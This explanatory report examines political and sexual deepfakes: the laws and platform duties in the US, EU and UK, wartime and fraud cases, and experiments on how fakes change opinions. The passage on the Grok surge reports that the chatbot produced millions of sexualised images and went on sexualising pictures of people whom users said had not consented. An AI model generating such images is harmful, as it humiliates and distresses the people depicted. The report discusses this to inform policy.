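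Labelling a sexual deepfake does not stop it from humiliating the person it depicts. In Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI*, researcher Riana Pfefferkorn describes the motive as an attempt to control and humiliate women whom the harasser cannot physically reach. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the EU ban on undressing apps through the European Parliament, says in the Parliament's *AI Act* that the apps serve to humiliate, degrade and objectify people, overwhelmingly women.

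A sexual deepfake can also distress the woman it depicts, even though she knows it is fake. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, told *Rolling Stone* in 2024 that one of her had stayed in her mind after she came across it.

A label can still limit some of the damage. Part of the harm to Hunter came from people who thought the video might be real, and a prominent notice might have convinced some of them that it was fake. Hidden marks could also help platforms find copies of a file they have agreed to remove.

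### Removal and the right to sue in the United States

The main American law is the Take It Down Act, enacted on 19 May 2025. Its criminal part forbids knowingly publishing intimate images, authentic or synthetic, without consent (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*). Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor.

The duty on platforms started a year later, on 19 May 2026. They must now offer a way to request removal, and take down the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The rule covers websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for user-generated content, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). During the Grok surge, publishing such an image could already be a federal crime, but the Act did not yet require the platform to remove it within 48 hours.

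Even if the duty had applied, it would not have covered many of the pictures. The Act's definition of an intimate image covers nudity, sexual fluids and sexually explicit conduct, so an ordinary bikini picture falls outside it, however degrading the woman finds it. A deepfake also counts only if a reasonable person could not distinguish it from an authentic picture. X would therefore not have had to remove all of the 3 million images in CCDH's estimate.

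Removal is also slow compared with production. CCDH calculated that Grok produced an average of about 190 sexualised images a minute. At that rate, it would have produced more than half a million in the 48 hours a platform has to deal with one request. The duty suits a case like Hunter's, where one video circulates, better than one where anyone can immediately make another version. Private messaging probably falls outside the Act, in which case the duty would not have covered the WhatsApp messages that carried her video either.

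The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the removal duty, and each violation can bring a civil penalty of $53,088. Before the deadline, its chairman wrote to 15 companies, including X, Meta, TikTok and Reddit, to remind them of it, according to the FTC (2026). The agency also opened a website for complaints. A day after the deadline, it sent warning letters to a dozen websites, Newsroom America reported. These early steps do not show how often platforms meet the 48-hour limit.

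Unlike the Take It Down Act, the DEFIANCE Act would let the person depicted in a sexual deepfake sue whoever made it. The Senate passed the bill on 13 January 2026, during the Grok scandal, but the House had not voted on it by 17 November, as CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reports. Hilton, who says that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, had returned to Congress to push for a vote.

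According to Semblen's guide, *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, the bill would let a person shown in a sexually explicit deepfake sue anyone who knowingly made or shared it, who asked for it and received it, or who kept it intending to share it. The plaintiff would have to show that the defendant knew she had not consented, or recklessly ignored the possibility. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was tied to assault, stalking or harassment, and she would have ten years to bring the case. A label saying that the image is fake would be no defence. The bill's drafters evidently see the harm as the women quoted above do.

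### The over-removal objection

Critics of the Take It Down Act, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, accept that intimate deepfakes do harm but object to the incentives the Act gives platforms. A platform risks a penalty if it leaves up an image it should have removed, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful post in good faith.

Reed Smith's *Covered platforms, are you ready to Take It Down*, a law firm's advice to its clients, explains that the FTC can prove its case with one complaint showing that someone made a valid request and that the image is still online. Suppose that a platform thinks a request has only a 1% chance of being valid, and that the FTC would penalise one in ten failures to comply. Leaving the post up would then cost the platform about $53 on average, far more than almost any single post earns. A platform that cared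 only about money would therefore remove nearly every post it was asked to remove.

The removal duty in the Take It Down Act matters for political speech because politicians can send requests too. In March 2025 President Trump told Congress that he would use the law himself, saying nobody was treated worse online. A few months later, an episode of the animated comedy *South Park* ended with a deepfake of a naked Trump walking through a desert. A reasonable person would recognise it as satire, but a moderator with a two-day deadline might remove it without checking. The criminal part of the Act makes an exception for matters of public concern, but the removal duty does not.

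Supporters of the law have a good answer to most of these objections. The law covers a narrow class of images, and very little political argument requires a realistic nude of an opponent. A removal request must identify the image, be signed and state that the person did not consent. Wrongly removing a joke is also easier to undo than leaving an intimate image up, because a platform can restore the joke but nobody can recall an image that thousands of people have saved.

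The answer is weakest just before an election, when restoring a satirical video two weeks later is little use to its maker. Giving the person who posted the material a right to appeal, and penalising false removal requests, would meet much of the objection without making victims wait.

The DEFIANCE Act avoids the problem in another way, because a judge decides before anyone has to pay or delete anything. *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, an appeal from Fight for the Future, another digital-rights group, supports the bill partly because it considers the bill specific enough to protect online speech from censorship. A right to sue may deter people and compensate victims, but it can't replace quick removal, because a lawsuit takes months and requires an identified defendant. Hunter would have had to find out who made her video before she could sue, while people were still sending it to each other.

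It is unclear whether over-removal is common under the Act, and the FTC's complaints site won't resolve this. The site takes complaints about platforms that fail to remove images or offer no way to request removal. It has no matching category for people whose lawful posts platforms have removed, so its records will make under-removal look like the only problem.

### Bans on undressing tools

Removal starts after the image exists. Several governments have therefore turned to the tools, often called "nudification" apps.

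An EU ban on nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026 through three new provisions in the AI Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that the agreement behind the ban forbids companies to sell AI systems in the EU for generating child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate content without consent. It also forbids them to sell systems that lack reasonable safety measures to prevent the generation of such material.

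The rule on safety measures is the more important of the two for a general chatbot. Grok's makers could say that they never built it to undress people, but they would still have to show that they had taken reasonable steps to stop users from doing so. The European Parliament's earlier position, in its *Artificial Intelligence Act*, would have exempted systems with "effective" safeguards. "Reasonable" sounds like an easier test, since a reasonable precaution can fail. Regulators will have to decide how often a safeguard can fail and still count as reasonable.

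In January 2026 British ministers said they would bring into force an offence of creating, or asking someone to create, intimate images without consent. They also said they would use a crime bill then before Parliament to outlaw the supply of nudification tools. The creation offence covers people who make a fake nude and keep it, whereas the US criminal ban applies only to people who publish one.

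In the United States, Minnesota passed its own ban on the technology, and in July xAI sued to block it. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, condemned the apps and Grok's part in the scandal, but argued that the state's law is hopelessly broad and violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A ban on a tool is harder to defend in an American court than a ban on publishing a particular image, because the software also has lawful uses. The EU's approach of asking for safeguards leaves more room for those uses.

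### Investigations and blocks

Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok by mid-January, and the Philippines followed, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). Philippine officials said on 21 January that they were ending their ban, days after it began, because xAI had agreed to modify the tool for the local market and remove its ability to create pornographic content. Losing a country's users seems to have led xAI to promise changes quickly, but the promise doesn't show that the changes worked.

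The British case shows how much longer a formal investigation takes. On 12 January 2026, Ofcom began investigating whether X had met its duties under the Online Safety Act, including its duty to protect users from intimate image abuse. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to block a service. Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content on 14 October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), after X fixed a separate fault that had let some users see pornography without proving their age. By that date, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding about the images that started the case.

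Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* notes that the Act does not cover images a chatbot creates in a one-to-one exchange, so Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service for making them. It could act only on what happened on X. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported in October that Reuters journalists had found Grok would still sexualise pictures of people even when the user said those people had not consented.

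Individual users have faced consequences sooner than the company. Police have arrested several people for using Grok to produce child sexual abuse material, in some cases after reports from X, according to Techdirt. By July xAI was a defendant in lawsuits over the images and had sued one of its users. SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, estimated Grok-related legal risks at more than €460 million in its stock market listing documents, Clubic reported.

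The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission's case against X under the act was also undecided in early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, although the chatbot was part of the platform. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. She argues that the EU may need to enforce its existing rules more than it needs new ones, and that if it cannot act here, where the illegality is clearest, it will struggle to act on disinformation.

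She is right that the existing law already gave the Commission grounds to act against X. But that law would not have addressed the whole problem, because its duty to assess risks falls only on very large services, and many undressing apps are small businesses. The new ban covers them too, and applies before anyone has uploaded a picture.

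## Case reports from war, fraud and impersonation

People also use deepfakes of politicians to try to make soldiers surrender or business leaders send money. Most of what we know about these uses comes from case reports, in which journalists, fact-checkers or officials describe one incident or a handful. A good case report can establish that a harm occurred and how, for example that a cloned voice on the telephone led to a bank transfer. It cannot show what would have happened without the fake, or how common such harms are, because undetected fakes go unreported.

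### Surrender videos in Ukraine

On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion began, a deepfake video of Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms appeared on a Ukrainian news site. The site had reportedly been hacked, according to Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022). The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of fact-checkers and researchers, says researchers regarded the video as the first deepfake used in an armed conflict.

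The hack mattered more than the video's poor quality because it put the fake where Ukrainians expected real news. Zelensky denied it the same day, and no evidence has emerged that any unit surrendered because of it. Perhaps the video was too crude, or the denial came quickly enough. The Ukrainian government had also warned two weeks earlier that such a fake might appear, and soldiers take orders from commanders rather than websites. One incident isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

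In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated AI-made videos in which two Ukrainian lawmakers seemed to call for surrender and peace talks. NewsGuard, which tracks false claims in the news, found that the clips drew about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026).

The summary calls this a sizable audience and suggests that the videos were meant to weaken Ukrainian support for the war. But the followers of pro-Kremlin channels presumably include many people who already want Ukraine to give up, and some of them live in Russia, so the clips may have reached few wavering Ukrainians. The lawmakers' fake message was easier to believe than Zelensky's, though, because a member of parliament cannot order a surrender, and viewers only had to accept that some politicians privately favoured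 one.

Some of these fakes contain obvious mistakes. The monitoring group Detector Media describes an earlier video of Rostyslav Shurma, a former deputy head of Zelensky's office, in which the face did not match the voice and Russian phrases kept appearing in the Ukrainian. Fact-checkers can't rely on such mistakes for long, since better tools will remove most of them.

### Other wartime fakes

Fake videos have also carried messages other than surrender. One showed Ruslan Stefanchuk, the speaker of Ukraine's parliament, announcing that only families with men in the armed forces would get heating, according to Ukrinform's *Russian fake news*. The state news agency saw the video as an attempt to undermine mobilisation. The policy would have been cruel, but the claim drew on real energy shortages and resentment about who was serving.

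Other fakes are aimed at Ukraine's allies. Ukrinform's *Deepfake from Turkey* describes a video in which Ukraine's top general and Zelensky's chief of staff appear to complain about kickbacks to the US senator Lindsey Graham. The people who spread it said a Turkish outlet had obtained the footage. Crediting a foreign outlet lends a fake some of the authority that the 2022 hack provided, without any hacking.

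In February 2026 doctored videos showed Hollywood actors urging European leaders to push Zelensky into a peace deal on Russia's terms. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation blamed Russia and publicly debunked the videos (Interfax-Ukraine, *Videos, allegedly featuring famous Hollywood actors calling for pressure on Ukraine, AI-generated*, 2026). Paternoster and Schumann (2026), of the broadcaster Euronews, found them on accounts with no followers, so the debunking may well have reached more people than some of the posts.

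A fake can spread without containing a false statement. EDMO (2025) reports that in August 2025 fact-checkers found an AI-made clip of Romania's prime minister announcing that the country would enter the war. But the most viral false claim EDMO detected that month was an AI picture that made European leaders look weak by showing them waiting in a White House corridor to see Donald Trump.

Deepfakes have also targeted Russians. According to VOA, one Telegram channel made a fake address by Trump to Vladimir Putin and later said it had wanted to "demoralize" the "most active Russians". The admission is useful because investigators usually have to infer a maker's motive. The channel also said it had done a good job, but gave no evidence.

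РАПСИ's *Устройство психологической атаки "новая мобилизация"* (2026), an investigation by a Russian legal news agency, describes deepfakes of officials that spread over four months alongside rumours of a new military call-up. The rumours also came with a forged decree, a fake news agency story and an invented order for 150,000 minibuses. The agency calls this an organised campaign, but its account needs outside confirmation because it was writing shortly before a parliamentary election, when the Russian authorities had good reason to dismiss talk of mobilisation as an attack. If the deepfakes did circulate with these other fakes, nobody could say how much of the alarm came from the deepfakes.

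Faked footage can also mislead people who map the front line from videos. *Russia is integrating AI models into its cognitive warfare campaign against Ukraine*, by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, describes how Russian sources add flag-waving soldiers to footage of places their troops have not entered, then mix the result with genuine clips. ISW counted at least 35 suspect videos between June and August 2026, and detection software flagged at least 10 as altered with high confidence. ISW thinks the true total is higher, though some of the rest could be genuine. The Financial Times later reported that Russian military units were using such videos to claim towns they did not control, according to New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026). Many of these videos may not be deepfakes, because the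 soldiers in them may not be real people.

Researchers disagree about how widely wartime fakes spread. Maitland and Lee (2025), of NewsGuard, write that false claims from a Russian operation called Storm-1516 often reach millions of views. In *Cheap Tricks*, a report from the network analysis company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) examined several well-documented influence campaigns. They found that AI had increased the campaigns' speed and scale, but that quality remained low and organic reach limited. Both findings could be right, because a network of fake accounts can generate many views without persuading many real users to share anything. Maitland and Lee's figure also covers false claims in every format, including AI-written websites, so it does not measure deepfake audiences.

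### Sudan: fake recordings and doubted real ones

Since April 2023, Sudan's army, led by Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group led by Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. Mohamed (2025) reports in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* that AI fakes are still a small part of the disinformation about the war, but that false accusations of AI fakery have also spread.

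Mohamed compared the replies to two posts on X. In one, from March 2024, the presenter Jonny Gould shared a recording in which al-Burhan seemed to order an attack on civilians. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, found that it was AI-made. In the other, from July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that opponents had used AI to make a real, embarrassing leaked recording of him, a clear attempt to exploit the liar's dividend.

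Mohamed took the most-liked written comments under each post, left out those with profanity, and labelled the rest as trusting the post, distrusting it, uncertain, irrelevant or indifferent to the truth. Mohamed then assigned each distrusting comment one to three themes, such as suspicion of the source, and went through the comments three times to keep the labels consistent.

Each label applied to the whole post, so distrusting Gould's post meant rejecting the recording or the story told about it, while distrusting Ardol's post meant rejecting the claim of fakery and therefore accepting a genuine recording.

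| Post | The recording | Comments | Distrusted the post | Trusted the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gould | AI-made, presented as real | 106 | 82.1% | 9.4% |
| Ardol | Real, dismissed as AI-made | 105 | 91.4% | 1.9% |

Few commenters appeared to be fooled by either post, but the themes of the comments suggest that more may have believed Gould's. Mohamed's theme percentages add up to about 100 even though a comment could have several themes, so they must be shares of all the theme labels. They match a total of 146 labels, which implies that 24 of the 87 distrusting comments accepted the recording, or at least did not dispute it, and objected only to what Gould said about it. One commenter argued that the RSF would bomb the buildings al-Burhan mentioned anyway, so the army might as well use them. Adding the 10 trusting comments, as many as 34 of the 106 comments, or about a third, may have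 come from people who thought the fake was real.

Only about 15 comments said that the recording was fabricated. Suspicion of Gould was far more common, and Mohamed concludes that people rejected the post mainly because it clashed with their politics. If so, a recording that suited their politics might have fooled them more easily. The comparison did not include one, so this is a plausible guess.

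Ardol's critics paid more attention to the recording itself. By the same calculation, about 45 of the 96 distrusting comments directly denied that AI had been used. Some pointed to overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang, which they thought AI could not yet produce. Others told Ardol to stand by what he had said. The technical argument was reasonable in 2023, but it weakens as voice cloning improves.

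Doubt about real footage was much more widespread in Hemedti's case. Early in the war, supporters of the army spread the claim that he was dead and dismissed new videos of him as AI fakes. Some people believed the videos showed a twin, a double or a humanoid robot. Mohamed cites a Beam Reports survey about the rumour. Of the 378 respondents who had seen a video of Hemedti after his reported death, 52.6% thought it was real, and the other 47.4% distrusted it or were unsure.

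Ardol's excuse helped only Ardol and the others on the tape, whereas many people wanted Hemedti to be dead. About a third of the survey's 557 respondents said the news had made them happy. Wishful thinking may explain much of the difference between 1.9% and 47.4%, but the gap does not measure its effect. The first figure comes from popular comments by people who chose to speak up, while the second comes from a survey and includes people who were merely unsure. Experiments on the liar's dividend can keep the scandal the same and change only the excuse.

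Also in Sudan, a member of the public used AI in March 2024 to make a recording in which Hemedti seemed to plot with civilian leaders before the war. Although the recording was publicly disclosed as AI-generated, people later shared it as authentic, as did national television.

### Scams and cloned officials

Fraud cases give some of the clearest evidence that a political deepfake has changed what someone did, because bank transfers leave a record. In February 2025, fraudsters phoned some of Italy's richest business figures, posing as the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and ministry staff, and apparently using a clone of Crosetto's voice. They asked for money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million, which police later traced and froze.

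A private caller like this needs to fool only one person, whereas a fake posted in public can draw hundreds of sceptical replies. Business leaders of Moratti's standing might well expect to hear from a minister, and the supposed secrecy of the matter discouraged them from checking with anyone else.

Other impostors want information. In July 2025 the US State Department warned its diplomats that someone had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing style. The impostor had contacted at least three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, but officials said the attempts had failed. Two months earlier the FBI had described a wider campaign in which impostors posed as senior US officials in text messages and AI voice messages, often to get into other officials' personal accounts.

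In September 2024 Senator Ben Cardin, then chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, joined a video call with an impostor who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. Cardin became suspicious when the caller pressed him for opinions on politically charged subjects, including missile strikes on Russian territory, and ended the call.

Scam advertisements work on a much larger scale. In 2025 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, identified 63 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram that used deceptive or fraudulent methods, including deepfakes of Trump and other politicians. Together they had spent $49 million on ads, though many of those ads may have contained no deepfake. Scammers are unlikely to keep buying ads that bring in less than they cost, but victims' losses are harder to establish, because people who report a fraud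 may not know, or may not mention, that the politician in the ad was fake.

### Private people in political fakes

Political fakes can also use the faces and names of people uninvolved in the dispute. In August 2026 a post on X revived a video that appeared to show a 23-year-old Ukrainian conscript sobbing and begging not to die. Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show Real Ukrainian Soldier Crying And Begging For Help* (2026) found that the man was AI-made, most likely from the likeness of a streamer based in Russia, and that the video had been online since 2025. As with the Canadian influencers in the network that McGill researchers traced, the streamer's face was useful because it was convincing, regardless of the streamer's views on the war.

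Two videos that circulated in October 2026 misused people's identities more directly. One, made to look like a newscast, attacked Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio. It included pictures of Haya Akbik, who had interned for Brown several years earlier, and other former staff. Akbik told the Associated Press that the claims the video attributed to her were "completely made up", according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). The other video showed a supposed former student of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, confessing to the camera.

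Using a real former intern makes the lie harder to check. A cautious viewer who looked up Akbik's name could have found that she had worked for Brown and taken this as confirmation of the rest.

Darren Linvill, a media forensics expert at Clemson University, judged that the videos probably came from Storm-1516. They resembled the network's 2024 clips about Kamala Harris and Tim Walz, and the accounts that shared them had shared its material before. This is good circumstantial evidence, but accounts that share one group's propaganda may also share another's. On 21 October two Democratic members of Congress had said that Russia was running a covert campaign against American politicians who support Ukraine (Pieder, 2026, *Russian disinformation campaign targets pro-Ukraine candidates ahead of midterms, lawmakers say*). Russia's embassy did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, and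 has denied interfering in earlier US elections.

Hany Farid, a deepfake specialist at Dartmouth College, concluded that AI had probably generated or altered both videos, but called the one about Brown a "fairly low-tech fake". The amount of AI in it makes little difference to Akbik, who complained that it used her name and reputation to support an allegation she had never made. An ordinary photograph with a false quotation could have done the same.

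Akbik also had far fewer ways to respond than Zelensky, who could address the country within hours. X removed the original posts and suspended the accounts behind them, but copies, some with hundreds of shares, were still online on 27 October, a week before the election. The Take It Down Act did not help her because the videos were not intimate images. If she sued for defamation, the makers would probably be beyond the reach of an American court.

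## Experiments on how deepfakes change opinions

Unlike case reports, experiments can show what would have happened without the fake, at least on a small scale. Researchers recruit people, usually online, assign them at random to watch or read different things, and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment means the groups should start out alike in their politics, age and trust in the news, so a clear difference in their answers almost certainly comes from what they saw.

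When an experiment compares the opinions of people who watched a deepfake with those of a comparison group, the meaning of the difference depends on what the comparison group saw. If it saw nothing, the difference is the combined effect of the false claim and the video. If it saw a genuine speech by the same politician, the difference is the effect of an outrageous speech compared with an ordinary one. If it received the same claim as text or audio, the difference isolates the effect of the video itself.

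Participants typically use a five- or seven-point scale to rate how believable the item was and how much they like or trust the politician, or how likely they are to vote for them. Researchers often convert the effects into standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 58th percentile.

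### Damage from fakes that few people believe

In *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) tested deepfakes of two politicians saying things wildly out of character. In the American video, Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the rioters who broke into the US Capitol and to suggest that Americans needed to fight to win their country back. In the Dutch video, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, seemed to deliver an extreme anti-immigrant monologue. Other participants watched a genuine political address.

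*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment with more than 3,000 adults in two countries. Participants answered questions at the start, two days later, and three days after that. In both countries, they found the fakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, but the fakes still lowered their opinion of the politician. Support fell most among people who had liked the politician beforehand. Opponents' ratings hardly changed, mostly because they were already low.

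The deepfakes hurt the politicians but not the causes they stood for. Americans who saw the deepfake of Pelosi did not become more sympathetic to the Capitol riot. Watching the video twice hurt Pelosi's reputation more than watching it once, but did not make its claims more believable.

Participants who read a point-by-point fact-check straight after watching believed the video even less than the others did, but their opinion of the politician did not recover. This looks like the continued influence effect.

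Low average belief would be weak evidence on its own that the video hurt Pelosi among people who didn't believe it, because a minority may still have believed it. If one viewer in five believed the video and marked Pelosi down by two points, and nobody else changed their rating, the average would still fall by 0.4 points. The fact-check is better evidence because it reduced belief, so support should have risen again if belief were the only source of the damage. But few people believed the video in the first place, so the fact-check had little belief to correct, and a small recovery in support would have been hard to detect.

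Petrova gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear whether the damage would matter in an election. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week, so a fake released in the summer is less worrying than one released the night before the vote.

The experiment also doesn't show how much AI contributed to the harm, because the comparison group watched an ordinary speech. A newspaper report that Pelosi had sided with the rioters might have done just as much harm.

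In *Do microtargeted deepfakes have real effects on political attitudes?* (2021), Dobber, Metoui and colleagues used a synthetic voice and AI lip-sync to make a deepfake of a politician making a disrespectful remark. Viewers thought less of him afterwards. Microtargeting, which means aiming a message at the people most likely to react to it, strengthened this effect, but only in a small subgroup.

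Fact-checks worked better in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025), which showed 2,085 people several fake scandals involving sex, corruption or prejudice. The videos substantially damaged reputations, and journalists' fact-checks reduced the damage. The difference may be due to how plausible the fakes were. A fact-check can undo only the harm that depends on people believing the fake, and a corruption scandal is easier to believe than Pelosi praising people who had attacked the Capitol. If so, fact-checks would help most against the fakes that deceive the most people, and would do little against those that cause harm through association or disgust.

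In another experiment, with 1,187 participants in the United States and the Netherlands, people found a deepfake with plausible content much more credible than implausible ones, but the implausible ones did more harm to the politician. Better software makes the picture more convincing, but the maker still faces a trade-off between shock and credibility when choosing what the politician says.

### Fake video compared with text and audio

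In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger tested whether a lie is worse as a video than as text or audio. They worked with technology companies and a professional actor to make their own deepfakes. Some participants watched these, while others read or heard equivalent false stories. *Deepfakes Fool Voters*, a summary of the paper, puts the sample at 5,750 Americans across two experiments.

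Deepfake videos convinced more than 40% of people that an invented scandal had really happened, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. A blog summary, *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?*, gives similar shares for all three formats: 42% for video, 42% for text and 44% for audio. Even with 1,000 people in each group, chance could easily produce a four-point gap, so audio's two-point lead is not evidence that it deceives more people.

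The deepfakes also made people think worse of their target, Senator Elizabeth Warren, by about as much as a negative campaign ad did. This matters for policy because attack ads are legal and familiar, and a deepfake that does no more damage than one is hard to call a new kind of threat to elections. The deepfakes were still lies, and two in five people believed them, but campaigns could spread equally effective lies before AI.

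Other researchers have had mixed results. Ching and colleagues searched for studies published up to April 2024 and found 22 on the effects of viewing deepfakes. Eight of them measured some effect on people's beliefs. Only six compared deepfakes with another format:

| What the researchers measured | Studies | Result for deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| False memories | 2 | No more than text produced |
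| Credibility of political falsehoods | 2 | No higher than for text |
| Credibility and vividness of false messages | 2 | Higher than for text, or text with a photo |

In one of the memory studies, participants saw deepfakes that put different actors into well-known films. Some later remembered films that nobody had made, but simple written descriptions produced as many false memories. *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation* (Hameleers, 2024) found that neither cheap fakes nor deepfakes were more believable than the same disinformation in text.

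This tally weights small and large experiments equally, and six studies are too few to settle the question. It is still some evidence against the common assumption that people trust a video almost automatically.

Later work has found much the same. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes Irish experiments that used invented stories, damaging but plausible, about Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister, and Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader. The researchers presented the stories as text, audio or video, then asked people whether they remembered the events and what they thought of the politicians. The deepfakes fooled some people but were not clearly more effective than plain text.

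Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, compared text with AI-made still images and with real videos taken out of context, using 982 Americans. Visual material was more effective than text only for a falsehood about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, where the out-of-context real video was the most effective format.

Dan is the main exception, finding that the videos caused reputational damage that text-only versions of the scandals did not. Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers measure. *Beyond Credibility* (2025) criticises the common practice of judging deception by credibility ratings, which can miss false beliefs and changes in attitude. A video and a headline may be equally believable while the video leaves a stronger impression of the person in it. But Barari and his co-authors also measured attitudes and found little difference, so this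 can't be the whole explanation. The choice of scandal may also matter. Hearing a politician use a slur is probably more shocking than reading about it, while a false claim about a tax plan may be just as effective in print.

Every format also gets the same attention in these experiments, which doesn't happen on a social media feed. Ching and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to share deepfakes than cheap fakes or fake audio. A video that is no more persuasive per viewer can still do more harm if more people share it.

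### The liar's dividend in experiments

Deepfakes may also change how people respond to genuine recordings. In 2020 Vaccari and Chadwick published an early experiment with 2,005 people, using a well-known deepfake of Barack Obama voiced by the comedian Jordan Peele for BuzzFeed. They cut out the part where Peele reveals the trick. They found no evidence that the video misled people, but it left many unsure whether it was true, and that uncertainty reduced their trust in news on social media.

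A politician can try to exploit that uncertainty. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested the tactic in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. They used real scandals in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. They chose politicians who had already left politics to avoid influencing anyone's vote.

In two of the experiments, half of the participants watched a video of the incident and half read a text version based on its transcript. Some then received an invented response in which the politician called the story misinformation or the video a deepfake. One version appealed to uncertainty by suggesting that nobody can tell what is true any more. The other blamed the politician's opponents, to rally supporters. A third group received no response.

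The table shows how much each excuse raised support for the politician, in standard deviations, compared with no response.

| Excuse | Text, February 2021 | Text, November 2022 | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| My opponents are behind this | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

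In the first experiment, about 44% of people who read a text report of the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. Either excuse reduced that share to between 32% and 34%.

In a separate experiment, politicians who called a scandal story misinformation also won more support than those who apologised, and at least as much as those who simply denied it. If a simple denial works about as well, much of the liar's dividend may come from denying the story rather than from anything specific to deepfakes. Claims of misinformation did not consistently reduce belief in the scandal, so some people may have welcomed a reason to keep supporting a politician they liked. The claims did not lower trust in the media.

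The results for video look reassuring, but they are less precise than they seem. With groups of equal size, the approximate margin of error for the difference between two of them, in standard deviations, is:

margin = 1.96 × √(2 ÷ people per group)

The 2021 experiment split 2,503 participants into six groups of about 417. This gives a margin of error of about 0.14 standard deviations, so the experiment could have missed a liar's dividend of 0.1, which political psychologists would call a small effect. The difference it found between text and video was only just statistically significant. The 2022 experiment was larger and had a margin of error of about 0.10.

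Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that the two excuses were not quite equivalent. A politician who denies a written story only has to suggest that somebody got it wrong, while one who calls a video a deepfake implies that somebody made the effort to fabricate it, which is a bigger and perhaps less plausible claim.

### Will video evidence still hold up?

In the 2021 experiment, 22% of participants had never heard of deepfakes. By the second experiment, in November 2022, that share had fallen to 8%, and one of the excuses had begun to work against video. Greater awareness is a natural explanation, but the experiments also differed in other ways. The second took place just after the midterm elections, when an appeal to party loyalty might have had more force, and it recruited participants through a different company.

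Newer evidence suggests that the excuse of calling a genuine video a deepfake can work. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports an experiment run in early 2024 with 182 people, most of them students, recruited through German-language websites. Participants watched genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, and imagined they had found it online with a claim that the speaker was drunk. They then read either an apology or a statement that the video was a deepfake.

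People who read the deepfake claim rated the politicians' leadership ability at 4.39 and 4.07 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 among those who read the apology. The deepfake claim also made people more inclined to think someone had manipulated the video.

That is a very large difference, but it probably exaggerates the liar's dividend. The experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent, and apologising for being drunk at work confirms the accusation, so some of the gap may be a penalty for the apology. The paper's own analysis supports this, because increased suspicion of the video accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.22-point effect, or about a sixth. Slurred speech is also unusually easy to blame on editing, as the slowed-down Pelosi video showed, and the German participants knew nothing about the politicians that might have made them doubt the excuse.

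Another experiment, which followed people over several days, avoided the problem of the apology. It found that calling an authentic video misinformation or disinformation made people trust it less, and that the effect lasted three days. The accusation did not change their views on the policy the video was about.

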